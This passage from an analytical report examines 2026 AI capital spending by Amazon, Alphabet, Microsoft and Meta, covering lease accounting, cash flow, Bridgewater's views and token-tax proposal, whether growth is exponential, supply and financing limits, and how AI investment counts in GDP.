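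An accounting change works in the other direction. It lowered Microsoft's forecast from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July, although the company said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. Microsoft now assumes that its data centers will last 25 years instead of 15. Under the old assumption, a 15-year lease covers a building's whole life, so it is a *finance lease*, which is treated much like a purchase and counted as capex. Under the new assumption, the same lease covers only 60% of the building's life, so it may count as an *operating lease*, which is treated as ordinary rent and left out of capex. By April's method, the July total would have been about $735–760 billion.

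Much of this spending was still to come. Microsoft had spent about $73 billion in the first half of the year and would have to spend about $102 billion in the second half to reach its forecast.

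## August to December 2026: record spending, scarcer cash and Bridgewater's smaller position

The four companies spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and over half of what they had spent in all of 2025. Three of them spent more cash than their operations brought in. Bridgewater still expected the build-out to grow, but it now had only a small position in AI infrastructure, and its leaders were campaigning for a tax on AI.

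### Third-quarter spending

The table uses Fitzgerald's count. The percentage for Microsoft is what the total implies after subtracting the other three.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 ($bn) | Change on the year | Forecast for 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about +30% | about 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 135–145 |
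| Total | 210.2 | +84% | 720–740 |

Bishop reported that Microsoft had expected to spend more than $50 billion. Because some capacity from outside suppliers arrived late, Hood cut the forecast for the calendar year from $175 billion to $170 billion. According to *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), the deliveries slipped to "the second half". That must mean the second half of Microsoft's fiscal year, January to June 2027, so Microsoft postponed this spending rather than cancelling it. The delay fits the co-CIOs' argument in January that physical shortages would limit AI capex before weak demand did.

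Microsoft was less cautious than its 30% growth in total capex suggests. Its cash capex, which leaves out finance leases, more than doubled to $39.4 billion. The total probably grew so much less partly because July's accounting change moved many leases out of capex.

The combined forecast for 2026 had risen in the spring and summer, but in October it fell from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by the same amount.

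The final total may still be higher. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. To meet their forecasts, Alphabet needed to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, Meta $49–59 billion and Microsoft about $52 billion. That leaves only about $40 billion for Amazon, half of what it spent in the third quarter, and Amazon gave no sign of cutting its spending that sharply. Amazon's $220 billion forecast covers only cash capex, whereas Fitzgerald also counts its finance leases, so by Fitzgerald's measure the year's total could exceed $740 billion even if every company keeps to its forecast.

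Amazon told analysts it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet still expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them, unless the industry agrees to slow down. Amazon conceded that spreading such spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but said it could fund the plan. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

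### How profitable companies ran short of cash

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter, but its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Its operations brought in about $42 billion of cash, and it spent 121% of that on capex, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

Profit stayed high because Alphabet spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. If all of its capex was for technical infrastructure, this equipment cost about $33 billion. Alphabet had to pay that immediately, but it will subtract only about $1.4 billion a quarter from its profits.

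These charges accumulate. If Alphabet bought $33 billion of servers every quarter, then after six years it would be subtracting the full $33 billion every quarter, for equipment bought over the previous 24 quarters. Its current profits reflect only a small part of the cost of the build-out.

Capex, a European Commission fine and a stockpile of parts for the TPU systems Alphabet sells to customers all contributed to the shortfall. The fine will not recur every quarter, and Alphabet should recover the money it spent on parts when it delivers the systems.

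The other companies' cash flow fell too. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Amazon accounts for almost two fifths of that decline. Its free cash flow went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, Chittum reported. The other three together still had about $105 billion over the twelve months, but in the third quarter only Microsoft's free cash flow was positive.

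Most of the decline came in the three months after June, when the twelve-month total fell by $88 billion from $150.6 billion. Another fall of that size would make the total negative. Amazon normally collects a lot of cash during the holiday season, which may prevent that in the fourth quarter, but all four companies were planning to spend more in 2027.

### Borrowing and promises to pay

Rijo reported that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes (a type of bond) and $12.4 billion of its own stock in the third quarter. The total was more than four times its shortfall, so Alphabet was also preparing for larger bills to come. It had still been buying back shares at the end of 2025. Selling new ones instead reduces each existing shareholder's stake in the company.

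Alphabet has also promised to spend far more than it has borrowed. At the end of September it had $924 billion of *purchase commitments*, contracts to buy things such as computing equipment and energy in the future. Leases that had not yet started and other obligations came to another $152 billion. Some of these commitments run past 2031, according to Rijo. A purchase commitment does not normally appear as debt in a company's accounts because the supplier has not delivered yet, but the company still has to pay when it does.

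The $924 billion is more than four and a half times Alphabet's planned capex for 2026 and much larger than the $568 billion of future revenue in the company's backlog. The comparison with the backlog is a little unfair, since Alphabet will use some of the capacity for search and advertising, which do not depend on long contracts. But if cloud customers ordered less than Alphabet expected, it could not cut its spending by nearly as much.

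These commitments make the forecast of more spending more likely to hold for the next few years. They also make a mistake more expensive, because a company that discovers in 2028 that it has ordered too much equipment will still be receiving and paying for it in 2029.

Part of Meta's build-out does not appear in its capex. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost a combined $41 billion. It will contribute about $8 billion, and its partners will fund the other $33 billion. This saves Meta cash now, but it will pay rent on the buildings for years, starting in 2028 in Texas and in 2029 in Louisiana.

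Losses could also spread between companies, because some suppliers invest in their own customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer rents a data center from a cloud company, which has borrowed money to fill it with the chip maker's chips. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses its investment and future orders, the cloud company loses its tenant, and the lenders may lose money. An investor who owns shares in the chip maker and bonds from the cloud company could then lose money on both, even though the two risks might have seemed separate.

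### Jensen's warning about capital

Jensen had been warning of a shortage of capital since the summer. Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026), an excerpt from a client call on 28 July, describes a "looming crunch for capital" at the AI labs. Jensen also saw three threats to the labs' revenue growth: regulation, difficulty getting customers to adopt AI, and competition from cheaper models.

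A video summary on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), *桥水：AI明年需要1万亿美元，OpenAI现金年初耗尽*, probably covers the same call. According to the summary, Jensen put the industry's capital needs at about $643 billion in 2026 and perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and thought OpenAI might need new funding in early 2027. The $643 billion is less than the four companies' planned capex alone, so it does not include everyone's spending. It may be the amount Jensen expected outside investors to provide, but the summary does not define it.

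An AI lab such as OpenAI is more exposed to a capital shortage than Alphabet is. Alphabet can pay for most of its capex with money from advertising and cloud services, and lenders know it could cut back. OpenAI has no comparable business, so if investors refuse to give it more money, it has to buy less compute.

The trouble would then spread to the four companies. OpenAI's contracts made up about 45% of Microsoft's backlog at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would have to find other tenants for a lot of capacity. That might be easy while compute is scarce, but much harder if several labs ran out of money at once.

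The third-quarter results do not show such a shortage among the strongest borrowers, since Alphabet raised $41 billion in three months. They do support the more basic point that the build-out had come to cost more than the companies could cover with their own cash. Jensen had named this in December 2025 as one of the reasons the boom had become more dangerous.

### Why Bridgewater held only a small position

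In September Jensen told The Information, a technology news site, that Bridgewater had only a small position in AI infrastructure. He said AI infrastructure had been an excellent trade two years earlier, but that prices now reflected most of the expected growth. Bridgewater's list of his articles and interviews, *Greg Jensen*, dates the interview to 17 September, and Dong (董) reported it for Wallstreetcn in *桥水基金：AI基建交易大多已被定价，仅持有“很小仓位”*.

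Bridgewater had modelled global data center construction and its effects on each part of the supply chain up to 2028, and was starting on 2029. Jensen thought the market might still slightly underestimate how much companies would build in 2028, but the gap was no longer large. His estimate assumed that nothing serious went wrong, and financing problems or construction delays could easily eliminate the gap.

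It may seem odd to forecast more spending and not want to own the companies that receive it. But an investor makes money from the difference between what happens and what the price already assumes. Suppose a chip maker's shares cost $100 because investors expect companies to spend $1,000 billion on AI in 2028, and the share price moves in proportion to that figure. You think there is an 80% chance that they will spend $1,050 billion, which would make the shares worth $105. You also think there is a 20% chance that financing trouble will hold spending to $800 billion, which would make them worth $80. The shares are then worth

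0.8 × $105 + 0.2 × $80 = $100

on average, exactly what they cost. You expect spending to beat the market's forecast, and even in the bad case it is higher than in 2026, but you have no reason to buy. You would do better with cash, which at least pays interest.

The four companies are now on course to spend almost three times what analysts in September 2024 expected six companies to spend. Someone who had forecast this correctly in 2024 could have made a lot of money.

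Bridgewater changed its mind gradually. In a paper on 7 January 2026, it said that many of the second-order consequences of AI capex were not priced in. In *Taking Stock of the New Paradigm* (2026), the public version of their July letter, the co-CIOs described the capex boom as "at least partly priced in". In September Jensen said most of it was priced in.

Jensen was now more interested in trades on adoption and disruption. An investor might bet on adoption by buying shares in an insurer that uses AI to process claims more cheaply than its rivals, or on disruption by selling short a software company whose customers can now write their own programs. Such trades require working out which companies will win and lose, which is harder than forecasting total spending, so more of the potential profit may be left.

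Dong writes that Bridgewater had cut its position. But the remarks Dong attributes to Jensen give only its current size, so it is unclear how much the firm sold or when. "Small" probably refers only to deliberate bets on infrastructure, since Bridgewater's S&P 500 index funds own many of the same companies.

The change makes it less plausible that Bridgewater published the forecast to talk up its AI infrastructure shares, since a firm trying to do that would hardly tell a journalist that most of the gains were gone. Bridgewater could still gain from persuading people that AI will disrupt other businesses, if it has bet against those businesses.

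### From warning about taxes to proposing one

In January the co-CIOs named heavy taxation and nationalization of AI companies as dangers for investors. On 27 July, Basil (2026) reported for Reuters that they had told clients regulation could destabilize the AI capex cycle. Eight days later, Jensen, Bridgewater chief executive Nir Bar Dea and two colleagues published a paper calling for immediate government action. Bridgewater's *Research & Insights* lists it as *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime*.

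Jensen and Bar Dea repeated the argument in a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *This is one of the most important policy decisions of our lifetime* (2026). They wrote that, according to Bridgewater's own analysis, AI could displace 18% of current American jobs within five years, and that governments had to act before the backlash arrived. In October they answered skeptics of regulation in The Economist. By then Bridgewater had held informal talks with policymakers from both parties in Washington.

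Jensen and Bar Dea's main proposal is a "token tax". Businesses typically pay AI developers for each token that a model reads or produces, and Jensen and Bar Dea regard this price as the closest thing to a wage for a machine. They argue that the current tax system encourages companies to replace people because it taxes only human labor. This is somewhat overstated, since AI companies pay tax on their profits, but an employer does owe payroll tax on a clerk's salary and not on tokens used to do the same work.

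The tax rate would be 35%, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership*, so a company buying $100 of tokens would pay $135. Bridgewater estimated the tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. That implies about $1.7 trillion of taxable AI sales a year if the figure is yearly, or an average of more than $400 billion a year if it is the total for 2027 to 2030. Either way, the estimate depends on very large growth in AI sales despite the tax. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

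The government could use some of the money to cut income taxes. It could also buy shares in leading American AI companies and divide them equally among citizens, who would own them directly. Jensen prefers giving out shares to paying cash because politicians would have less control over the shares. Jensen and Bar Dea also worry that the government might manage the shares badly or corruptly if it kept them.

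The poorer half of American households had $0.37 trillion in shares and stock funds in mid-2026, against $16.15 trillion for the richest 0.1%, according to Federal Reserve figures in Pringle (2026), *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*. If the government spent all $600 billion on shares and divided them equally, the poorer half would get about $300 billion, nearly doubling their holdings. But each citizen would get less than $2,000, which would not support somebody for long after losing a job.

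President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had both already raised the idea of government stakes in AI companies in June, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Sanders introduced a bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund on 18 June, according to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*. Bridgewater's version of public ownership differs mainly in giving the shares to individuals.

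Jensen and Bar Dea admit that many details of the tax need work. Different models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and companies might replace American workers with models hosted abroad. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) address the second problem in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* by proposing to collect the tax at the point of sale, so that it depends on where the customer uses the AI, not where the model runs.

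The free-market Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that supporters of a similar tax on compute are overconfident in their predictions about decades of technological change. Bridgewater's figure of 18% is open to the same criticism. If far fewer people lose their jobs, the tax would mostly make a useful technology more expensive.

The firm also wants much stricter safety rules. Jensen and Bar Dea think governments should regulate how companies develop and use models, not only which ones they release, because an unreleased model can also cause serious damage. Bridgewater has proposed that officials regularly interview employees of AI labs about the risks of new models.

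In the September interview, Jensen suggested treating any company with more than about 5% of American or global compute like a systemically important bank, one so large that its failure could damage the whole economy. Yang (杨) writes in *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管* that Jensen was also open to a limit on how much compute one company may own. The effect on the spending forecast would depend heavily on the type of limit. A limit of 10% of all compute, for example, would still let each company grow as fast as the industry, while a limit on the absolute amount would stop the largest companies from expanding, however much money they had.

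The proposals partly fit the January letter. A moderate tax might prevent the punitive taxes or nationalization that the co-CIOs feared, and buying shares at the market price is much better for shareholders than having the state seize them. But the token tax that Bridgewater recommended would make AI more expensive to use, which would reduce demand for compute and the return on data centers. Bridgewater had just told clients that such a tax could slow the boom.

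Jensen and Bar Dea wrote that Bridgewater would be "disproportionately subject" to the taxes and rules they proposed, because it uses so much AI. They also counted it among the firms that would gain from uninterrupted growth in AI. A month later, Jensen said the firm had little invested in AI infrastructure, which makes its potential loss from the proposals look smaller. *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026), an article on HedgeCo.Net, cites observers who thought Bridgewater's investments could benefit if people resisted AI less. It also mentions critics who saw the proposed government share purchases as another form of public support for the industry. A government that has to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of AI shares would probably push up their price.

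### The dispute over a bubble

Ray Dalio, whose views are no longer Bridgewater's, thinks AI is both a bubble and one of the most important technologies ever. In a World Economic Forum video in September, he said that investors get excited about a great new technology, put too much money into it and create debt, which leads to a bubble and then a bust. He expected this one to have "devastating effects on many people". On 7 October he said that the AI boom had entered a "classic bubble", according to Insider Monkey's *Billionaire Ray Dalio Is Going All-In on AI and Chip Stocks*.

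The internet is the obvious precedent. Pringle points out that the Nasdaq index rose 86% in 1999 and by October 2002 had fallen 77% from its peak. The co-CIOs had noted in April 2025 that a technology can succeed while its investors lose money.

Conrad DeQuadros, head of economics at Citi Wealth, argued the opposite in August. He wrote that companies' profit margins shrank in earlier investment bubbles, but this time American companies' margins were close to record highs. The companies had also begun the boom with strong finances. Companies like that can survive a few bad investments, whereas many internet startups in 2000 had no profits.

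High margins are weaker evidence than they look, because a boom in capital spending temporarily raises total profits. Suppose Acme buys $12 billion of chips and expects to use them for six years. If the chip maker earns $7 billion on the sale, it reports that profit right away, while Acme subtracts only $2 billion from its profits in the first year. Together the two companies look $5 billion more profitable before Acme has earned anything from the chips. If Acme then stops buying, the chip maker's profit disappears, but Acme still subtracts $2 billion a year for five more years.

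The companies' finances have also changed since DeQuadros wrote. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have all reported negative free cash flow for the same quarter. They are still very rich, but they rely on lenders much more than they did a year ago.

The best evidence against a bubble is that customers are paying. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, and Microsoft's customers still wanted more capacity than it had. In 2000, by contrast, telecommunications companies had laid a lot of fiber-optic cable that nobody was using. But some products still cost too much to run. Meta said its Muse AI was "very compute-intensive" and that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Muse could become profitable if Meta achieves that improvement and sales are large enough, so an investor in Meta has to believe in both.

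Bridgewater is less gloomy than Dalio. Jensen said in September 2026 that most of the growth was priced in, meaning that prices were roughly right if the build-out went as planned. Such prices leave little room for disappointment, but expected earnings still justify them, so they are not a bubble by the firm's 2024 definition. According to Bridgewater's *Managing CIO Greg Jensen Shares Our Global Outlook*, Jensen said on a client call in October that different markets were pricing in very different futures. If so, some markets' prices must be wrong, though not necessarily those of AI shares.

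Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has suggested that parts of the AI industry are in a bubble and others are not. This seems the most reasonable reading of the autumn's figures. Microsoft had positive free cash flow and customers waiting, while OpenAI might need new funding within months. If lenders lost confidence, Microsoft could build more slowly, but OpenAI might not be able to pay for the compute it had already ordered.

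## Whether the spending has grown exponentially

The four companies' capex grew by 66% in 2025 and will grow by about 75% in 2026 if they keep to their forecasts. So far, the word "exponential" in the January letter has been accurate, and if anything a slight understatement. Most forecasts for 2027 show slower growth, although the companies would still spend about $1 trillion.

### The calculation

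The most useful yearly record is *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* on Fitzgerald's website, Platformonomics. It counts spending by calendar year and includes equipment the companies acquired through finance leases. Its totals are $251 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025, the latter slightly more than Bridgewater's $410 billion. For 2026, its table uses the midpoint of the companies' October forecasts.

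| Company | 2025 ($bn) | 2026 forecast ($bn) | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 220 | 61% | 63% |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 200 | 74% | 119% |
| Meta | 72.2 | 140 | 84% | 94% |
| Microsoft | 118 | 170 | 56% | 44% |
| Total | 416 | 730 | 66% | 75% |

Each year's total is therefore 1.66 and then 1.75 times the one before. At those rates spending doubles in about 16 and 15 months. (Bridgewater's total for 2025 would make the ratios 1.63 and 1.78.)

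Growth by a fixed amount each year does not fit the figures. Spending rose by $165 billion in 2025, and the same increase again would have brought it to only $581 billion in 2026.

All of the acceleration comes from Alphabet. The other three companies' combined spending grew by 64% in 2025 and will grow by 63% in 2026, a nearly constant percentage rate.

Still, three yearly totals are too few to show that the growth is exponential. A quadratic, in which the yearly increase rises by a fixed $149 billion, fits all three exactly. It would give $1.19 trillion in 2027, while exponential growth at the average rate of the past two years would give $1.24 trillion, so another year of data might not distinguish them. By 2030, the quadratic would reach $3.5 trillion and the exponential $6.2 trillion.

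Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* uses a longer series, built from quarterly filings. It found that capex at the four companies plus Oracle had grown by 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In February 2026, Epoch AI extended this trend and predicted $155.1 billion for the first quarter. The five companies spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One quarter is a short test, but an accurate forecast is better evidence of exponential growth than a curve fitted to totals that were already known.

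The same trend gives $770 billion for 2026. That was more than companies and analysts expected in February. By October the four companies' own forecasts totaled $720–740 billion, so Oracle would need to spend only $30–50 billion for the five to reach $770 billion.

### Counting the same thing every year

Capex totals are hard to compare because companies treat leases differently. If Microsoft leased $10 billion of servers for five years under a finance lease, its headline capex would include the full $10 billion when the lease began. For the same lease, Meta's would include the repayments, so it would rise by about $2 billion a year, as EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) indicates in its account of Meta's third quarter. Amazon's forecast covers cash capex, so it would not include the lease.

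Mixing these definitions can make growth rates badly wrong. Microsoft spent about $29 billion through finance leases in 2025. If an analyst leaves that out of the 2025 total but uses Microsoft's full 2026 forecast, the four companies' growth appears to be 89%.

Microsoft's figures are also easy to misread because its financial year ends in June. It reported the three months to September 2026 as the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. Its capex in the 2026 financial year was about $145 billion, $25 billion less than its forecast for calendar 2026. Adding the financial-year figure to the other companies' calendar-year totals would understate the build-out.

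The 2026 total is also partly a forecast, and the companies' forecasts have been both too high and too low. Microsoft spent less than it expected in the third quarter because of late deliveries, but the four companies' October forecasts were about 12% higher than their first plans for the year.

Taken literally, the October forecasts imply spending of $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, between 2% less and 7% more than in the third. That would be an abrupt slowdown, since spending had risen 22% between the second and third quarters.

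The apparent slowdown comes entirely from Amazon. Part of it probably reflects finance leases, which Fitzgerald counts but Amazon's forecast excludes. But in 2025 these made a difference of only about $3 billion, so either Amazon is leasing far more than it did then, or it will spend much less in the fourth quarter, or it will exceed its forecast.

The table shows how much these problems affect the year's figures. The second row adds back the roughly $15 billion that an accounting change removed from Microsoft's forecast in July. The third row also assumes that Amazon spends as much in the fourth quarter as it did in the third.

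| Method | 2026 total ($bn) | Growth on 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| October forecasts | 730 | 75% |
| Microsoft's leases counted as before July | 745 | 79% |
| Same, with Amazon repeating its third quarter | about 783 | about 88% |

Growth is faster than in 2025 on every row, so the definitions affect how much spending accelerated but not whether it did.

### How much of the growth is higher prices

Higher prices are a more serious problem for the forecast than leases. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion in spending it planned in April to more expensive components. If higher prices accounted for the same share of spending at the other three companies, they would make up about $96 billion of the year's $730 billion. Without that $96 billion, the total would be $634 billion, and growth would be 52%, less than in 2025.

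This estimate is rough because Amazon and Google design many of their own chips and may have been less affected by price rises, and because Microsoft did not publish a similar figure for 2025. But other companies face price rises too. The market researcher TrendForce expects them to continue in 2027, with component costs raising the average price of a rack of AI servers, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

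The companies' spending accelerated in 2026, but the amount of equipment they bought may not have. An investor in a memory manufacturer benefits either way, but compute is a better guide than spending to how quickly AI will improve.

### Dollars and compute

New compute has grown faster than spending because each generation of chips delivers more performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but has roughly 200 times the performance. Across all AI chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar rose about 49% a year after inflation.

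In 2025, buyers worldwide spent about $196 billion on the chips in Epoch's data, 63% more than the year before. Each dollar bought 91% more computing performance, so the total performance they bought roughly tripled. These performance figures come from manufacturers' specification sheets, and real programs rarely reach them.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is also exponential growth, but much slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

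The compute and capex estimates support each other. If new compute grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, spending on chips must be growing by a factor of 2.5 / 1.49, or about 1.68. That is very close to the growth in capex, although capex includes buildings as well as chips, while chip sales include every buyer. The four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

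Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for compute in general, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It grew faster largely because newer chips are much better suited to running agents. Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

Because chips are also improving, slower growth in spending need not slow AI progress. If spending on chips grew by only 37% in a year and performance per dollar improved at its usual rate, companies would still buy about twice as much new compute as the year before.

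However, the leading AI labs' demand for compute has grown even faster than the supply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The labs can grow this fast while others own most of the chips, but if a lab's budget grows fourfold a year while the industry's grows 1.7-fold, the lab's share more than doubles every year. Once the labs use most of the world's AI compute, they can only grow as fast as the total. Epoch argues that speeding up the whole build-out at that point would require dramatic economic changes, since AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

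### What 2027 would have to look like

For their spending to keep growing by 66–75% a year, the four companies would have to spend $1.2–1.3 trillion in 2027. The $1 trillion that analysts often mention would be a rise of only 37%. In dollars, that rise would be $270 billion, smaller than the $314 billion increase in 2026.

The average forecast is slightly higher. The investment bank Jefferies put it at $1.04 trillion on 5 November, according to *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. That would be an increase of 42%, or $310 billion, which is almost the same dollar increase as in 2026. Analysts are in effect forecasting a change from exponential growth to growth by a fixed amount.

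Analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending, though. In January they expected Alphabet to spend $119.5 billion in 2026, and it now plans to spend about $200 billion. The companies' own first plans for 2026 were closer, but still 12% too low. If the 2027 consensus is too low by the same percentage, spending will reach about $1.17 trillion, just short of what a constant growth rate would produce.

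TrendForce's broader count, which covers nine cloud providers including Oracle and four Chinese companies, shows faster growth. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce expects their capex to more than double to $957 billion in 2026 and then exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027. The 2027 increase would be about 60%, up from the 50% TrendForce had previously forecast. These figures are hard to reconcile with Fitzgerald's. If both were right, spending by the five companies missing from Fitzgerald's count would have risen from about $49 billion to $227 billion in one year, so TrendForce probably defines capex differently.

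Morgan Stanley tried to include the leases that capex leaves out. Zhang (张) reports in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”* for Wallstreetcn that the bank estimates hyperscalers and *neoclouds* (newer companies that rent out AI chips) will invest about $980 billion in AI in 2026, $1.58 trillion in 2027 and $1.81 trillion in 2028. The growth rate falls from about 100% to 60% and then 14%. This is much like the levelling-off path, in which the dollar increases keep growing for a while after the percentage starts to shrink. The steep drop in 2028 may be partly because companies have not yet published plans for that year.

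Goldman Sachs's longer projection also levels off. In June 2026 the bank forecast that the four companies would spend more than $5 trillion through the end of the decade, investingLive (2026) reported. If that covers 2026 to 2030, they would spend an average of a little over $1 trillion a year after 2026. If their spending instead grew 66% every year, it would total about $12.8 trillion over those five years. Goldman made this forecast before the companies raised their plans in July, so it may be too low, but spending would have to be more than double the forecast to keep growing at 66% a year through 2030.

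Bridgewater gave no end date for the exponential growth it forecast, so slower growth in 2027 would not clearly refute the January letter. It would mean that "exponential" had been accurate for about a year after the co-CIOs used the word.

### What limits the growth

The co-CIOs wrote that shortages of physical inputs would limit AI capex before weak demand did. In 2026 they were right about demand. Epoch's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in the spring that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only three- to fourfold. They warned that the two are hard to compare, and such a gap cannot last, because providers have to raise prices or turn customers away. Still, Microsoft had more orders than it could fill in October. The number of customers using its Copilot assistants on metered billing had grown by more than 75% in one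 quarter, according to Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026).

The physical shortages were also real, and the components in short supply changed over time. Epoch AI found that the main bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Factories could make enough of the processors themselves. By autumn 2026, Morgan Stanley considered ordinary memory chips a key bottleneck, although it expected supply to grow and price increases to slow.

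Power equipment will probably take longer to catch up. The manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out of gas turbines until 2029, according to Morgan Stanley, and its prices have risen from $1,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt since the early 2020s. At that price, the turbines for a one-gigawatt data center cost about $3 billion, a small part of the $47 billion that Bridgewater estimates for the whole project. The wait is therefore a bigger problem for developers than the price.

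Epoch estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so a company that approves one in December 2026 will not have it until late 2028. This delays the response to a shortage but makes spending in 2027 fairly predictable, because the companies are already building much of what they will pay for that year.

But because physical shortages also raise prices, they limit spending less than they limit how much companies can build. They slow spending only when companies have nothing to pay for yet, as with Microsoft's late deliveries.

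Financing directly limits how much the companies can spend. Jensen acknowledged this in February, when he wrote that they were right to invest as fast as they "physically and financially can". The four companies' operations brought in about $580 billion of cash in 2025. If that grows by 20% a year, it will reach about $836 billion in 2027. Spending $1.2–1.3 trillion would then leave them about $375–445 billion short, before they paid any dividends. Spending the $1.04 trillion that analysts forecast would leave them about $200 billion short. Exponential growth would therefore require roughly twice as much outside money as the analysts' forecast.

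Lenders had become more nervous by November. Jefferies found that the extra interest companies pay on their bonds had risen markedly, and so had the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's failure to pay. The bank thought investors were becoming less willing to finance AI projects, and that the credit market could determine when the boom turned. Its columnist Christopher Wood suggested the race in capital spending might peak in 2026 or at least pause.

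The four companies' spending looks unlikely to peak in 2026. Alphabet and Amazon have told investors they will spend significantly more in 2027, and Alphabet has signed contracts that would be hard to get out of. Morgan Stanley is much more optimistic about the returns. It expects new capacity to earn 25–50% a year on the money invested, which would easily cover the interest. The bank has an incentive to be optimistic because it earns fees when companies raise money, but if returns are even half what it expects, lenders have good reason to keep lending.

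The limits will probably affect companies differently. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies with lower credit ratings to have more trouble raising money and to suffer more from higher interest rates. If one of them cancels a project, its place in the queue for turbines and memory may go to Amazon or Microsoft. The four companies' spending could then keep growing quickly for a while even as the rest of the industry slowed.

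## How far AI spending has reshaped growth, jobs and prices

AI investment accounted for about a third of American economic growth in the year to mid-2026, after subtracting imports. Bridgewater's co-CIOs were right that it would change the economy, but most outside estimates of its effect on growth are well below the firm's early-January estimate. AI investment has made computers and memory chips much more expensive, though consumer prices overall rose at an annual rate of only 2.1% in the third quarter of 2026. AI has not yet clearly raised productivity.

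### Why imported chips do not count

Economists can calculate GDP by adding up what everyone buys:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is consumer spending, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Suppose a company building a data center spends $60 on imported servers and $40 on American builders and equipment. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $60, so GDP rises by $40.

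The imported servers leave GDP unchanged, because the $60 subtracted as imports (M) cancels the $60 counted as investment (I). Analysts say that AI imports took 1.5 points off growth, but the economy would have grown that much faster without them only if American factories had made the same equipment.

Delays between importing and installing equipment make the quarterly figures erratic. If $60 of servers arrive in September and the company installs them in November, they count as imports in the third quarter and as computer investment in the fourth. GDP is still correct, because goods in a warehouse count as inventories, which are also part of investment. But someone who compares only computer investment with computer imports sees a loss of $60 in one quarter and a gain of $60 in the next.

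Official statistics have no line for AI, so economists piece an estimate together from broader categories. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up software, data centers, power facilities and computers. All three work at the Federal Reserve Board. Leaving aside a small correction for compounding, they calculate each category's contribution as

contribution = 4 × s × r

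where s is the category's share of GDP in the previous quarter, r is its percentage growth during the quarter, and the 4 turns a quarterly rate into a yearly one. If computers make up 1% of GDP and companies buy 8% more of them in a quarter, the contribution is 4 × 0.01 × 8, or 0.32 percentage points. The growth rate excludes price changes. A company that pays 20% more for the same number of chips has higher capex but adds nothing to real GDP.

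The three economists then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Trade statistics don't show whether an imported computer went to a data center or a home, so the economists count only a fraction of these imports, equal to capital goods' share of all imports of capital and consumer goods. If the country imports $120 billion of capital goods and $80 billion of consumer goods, they count 60%.

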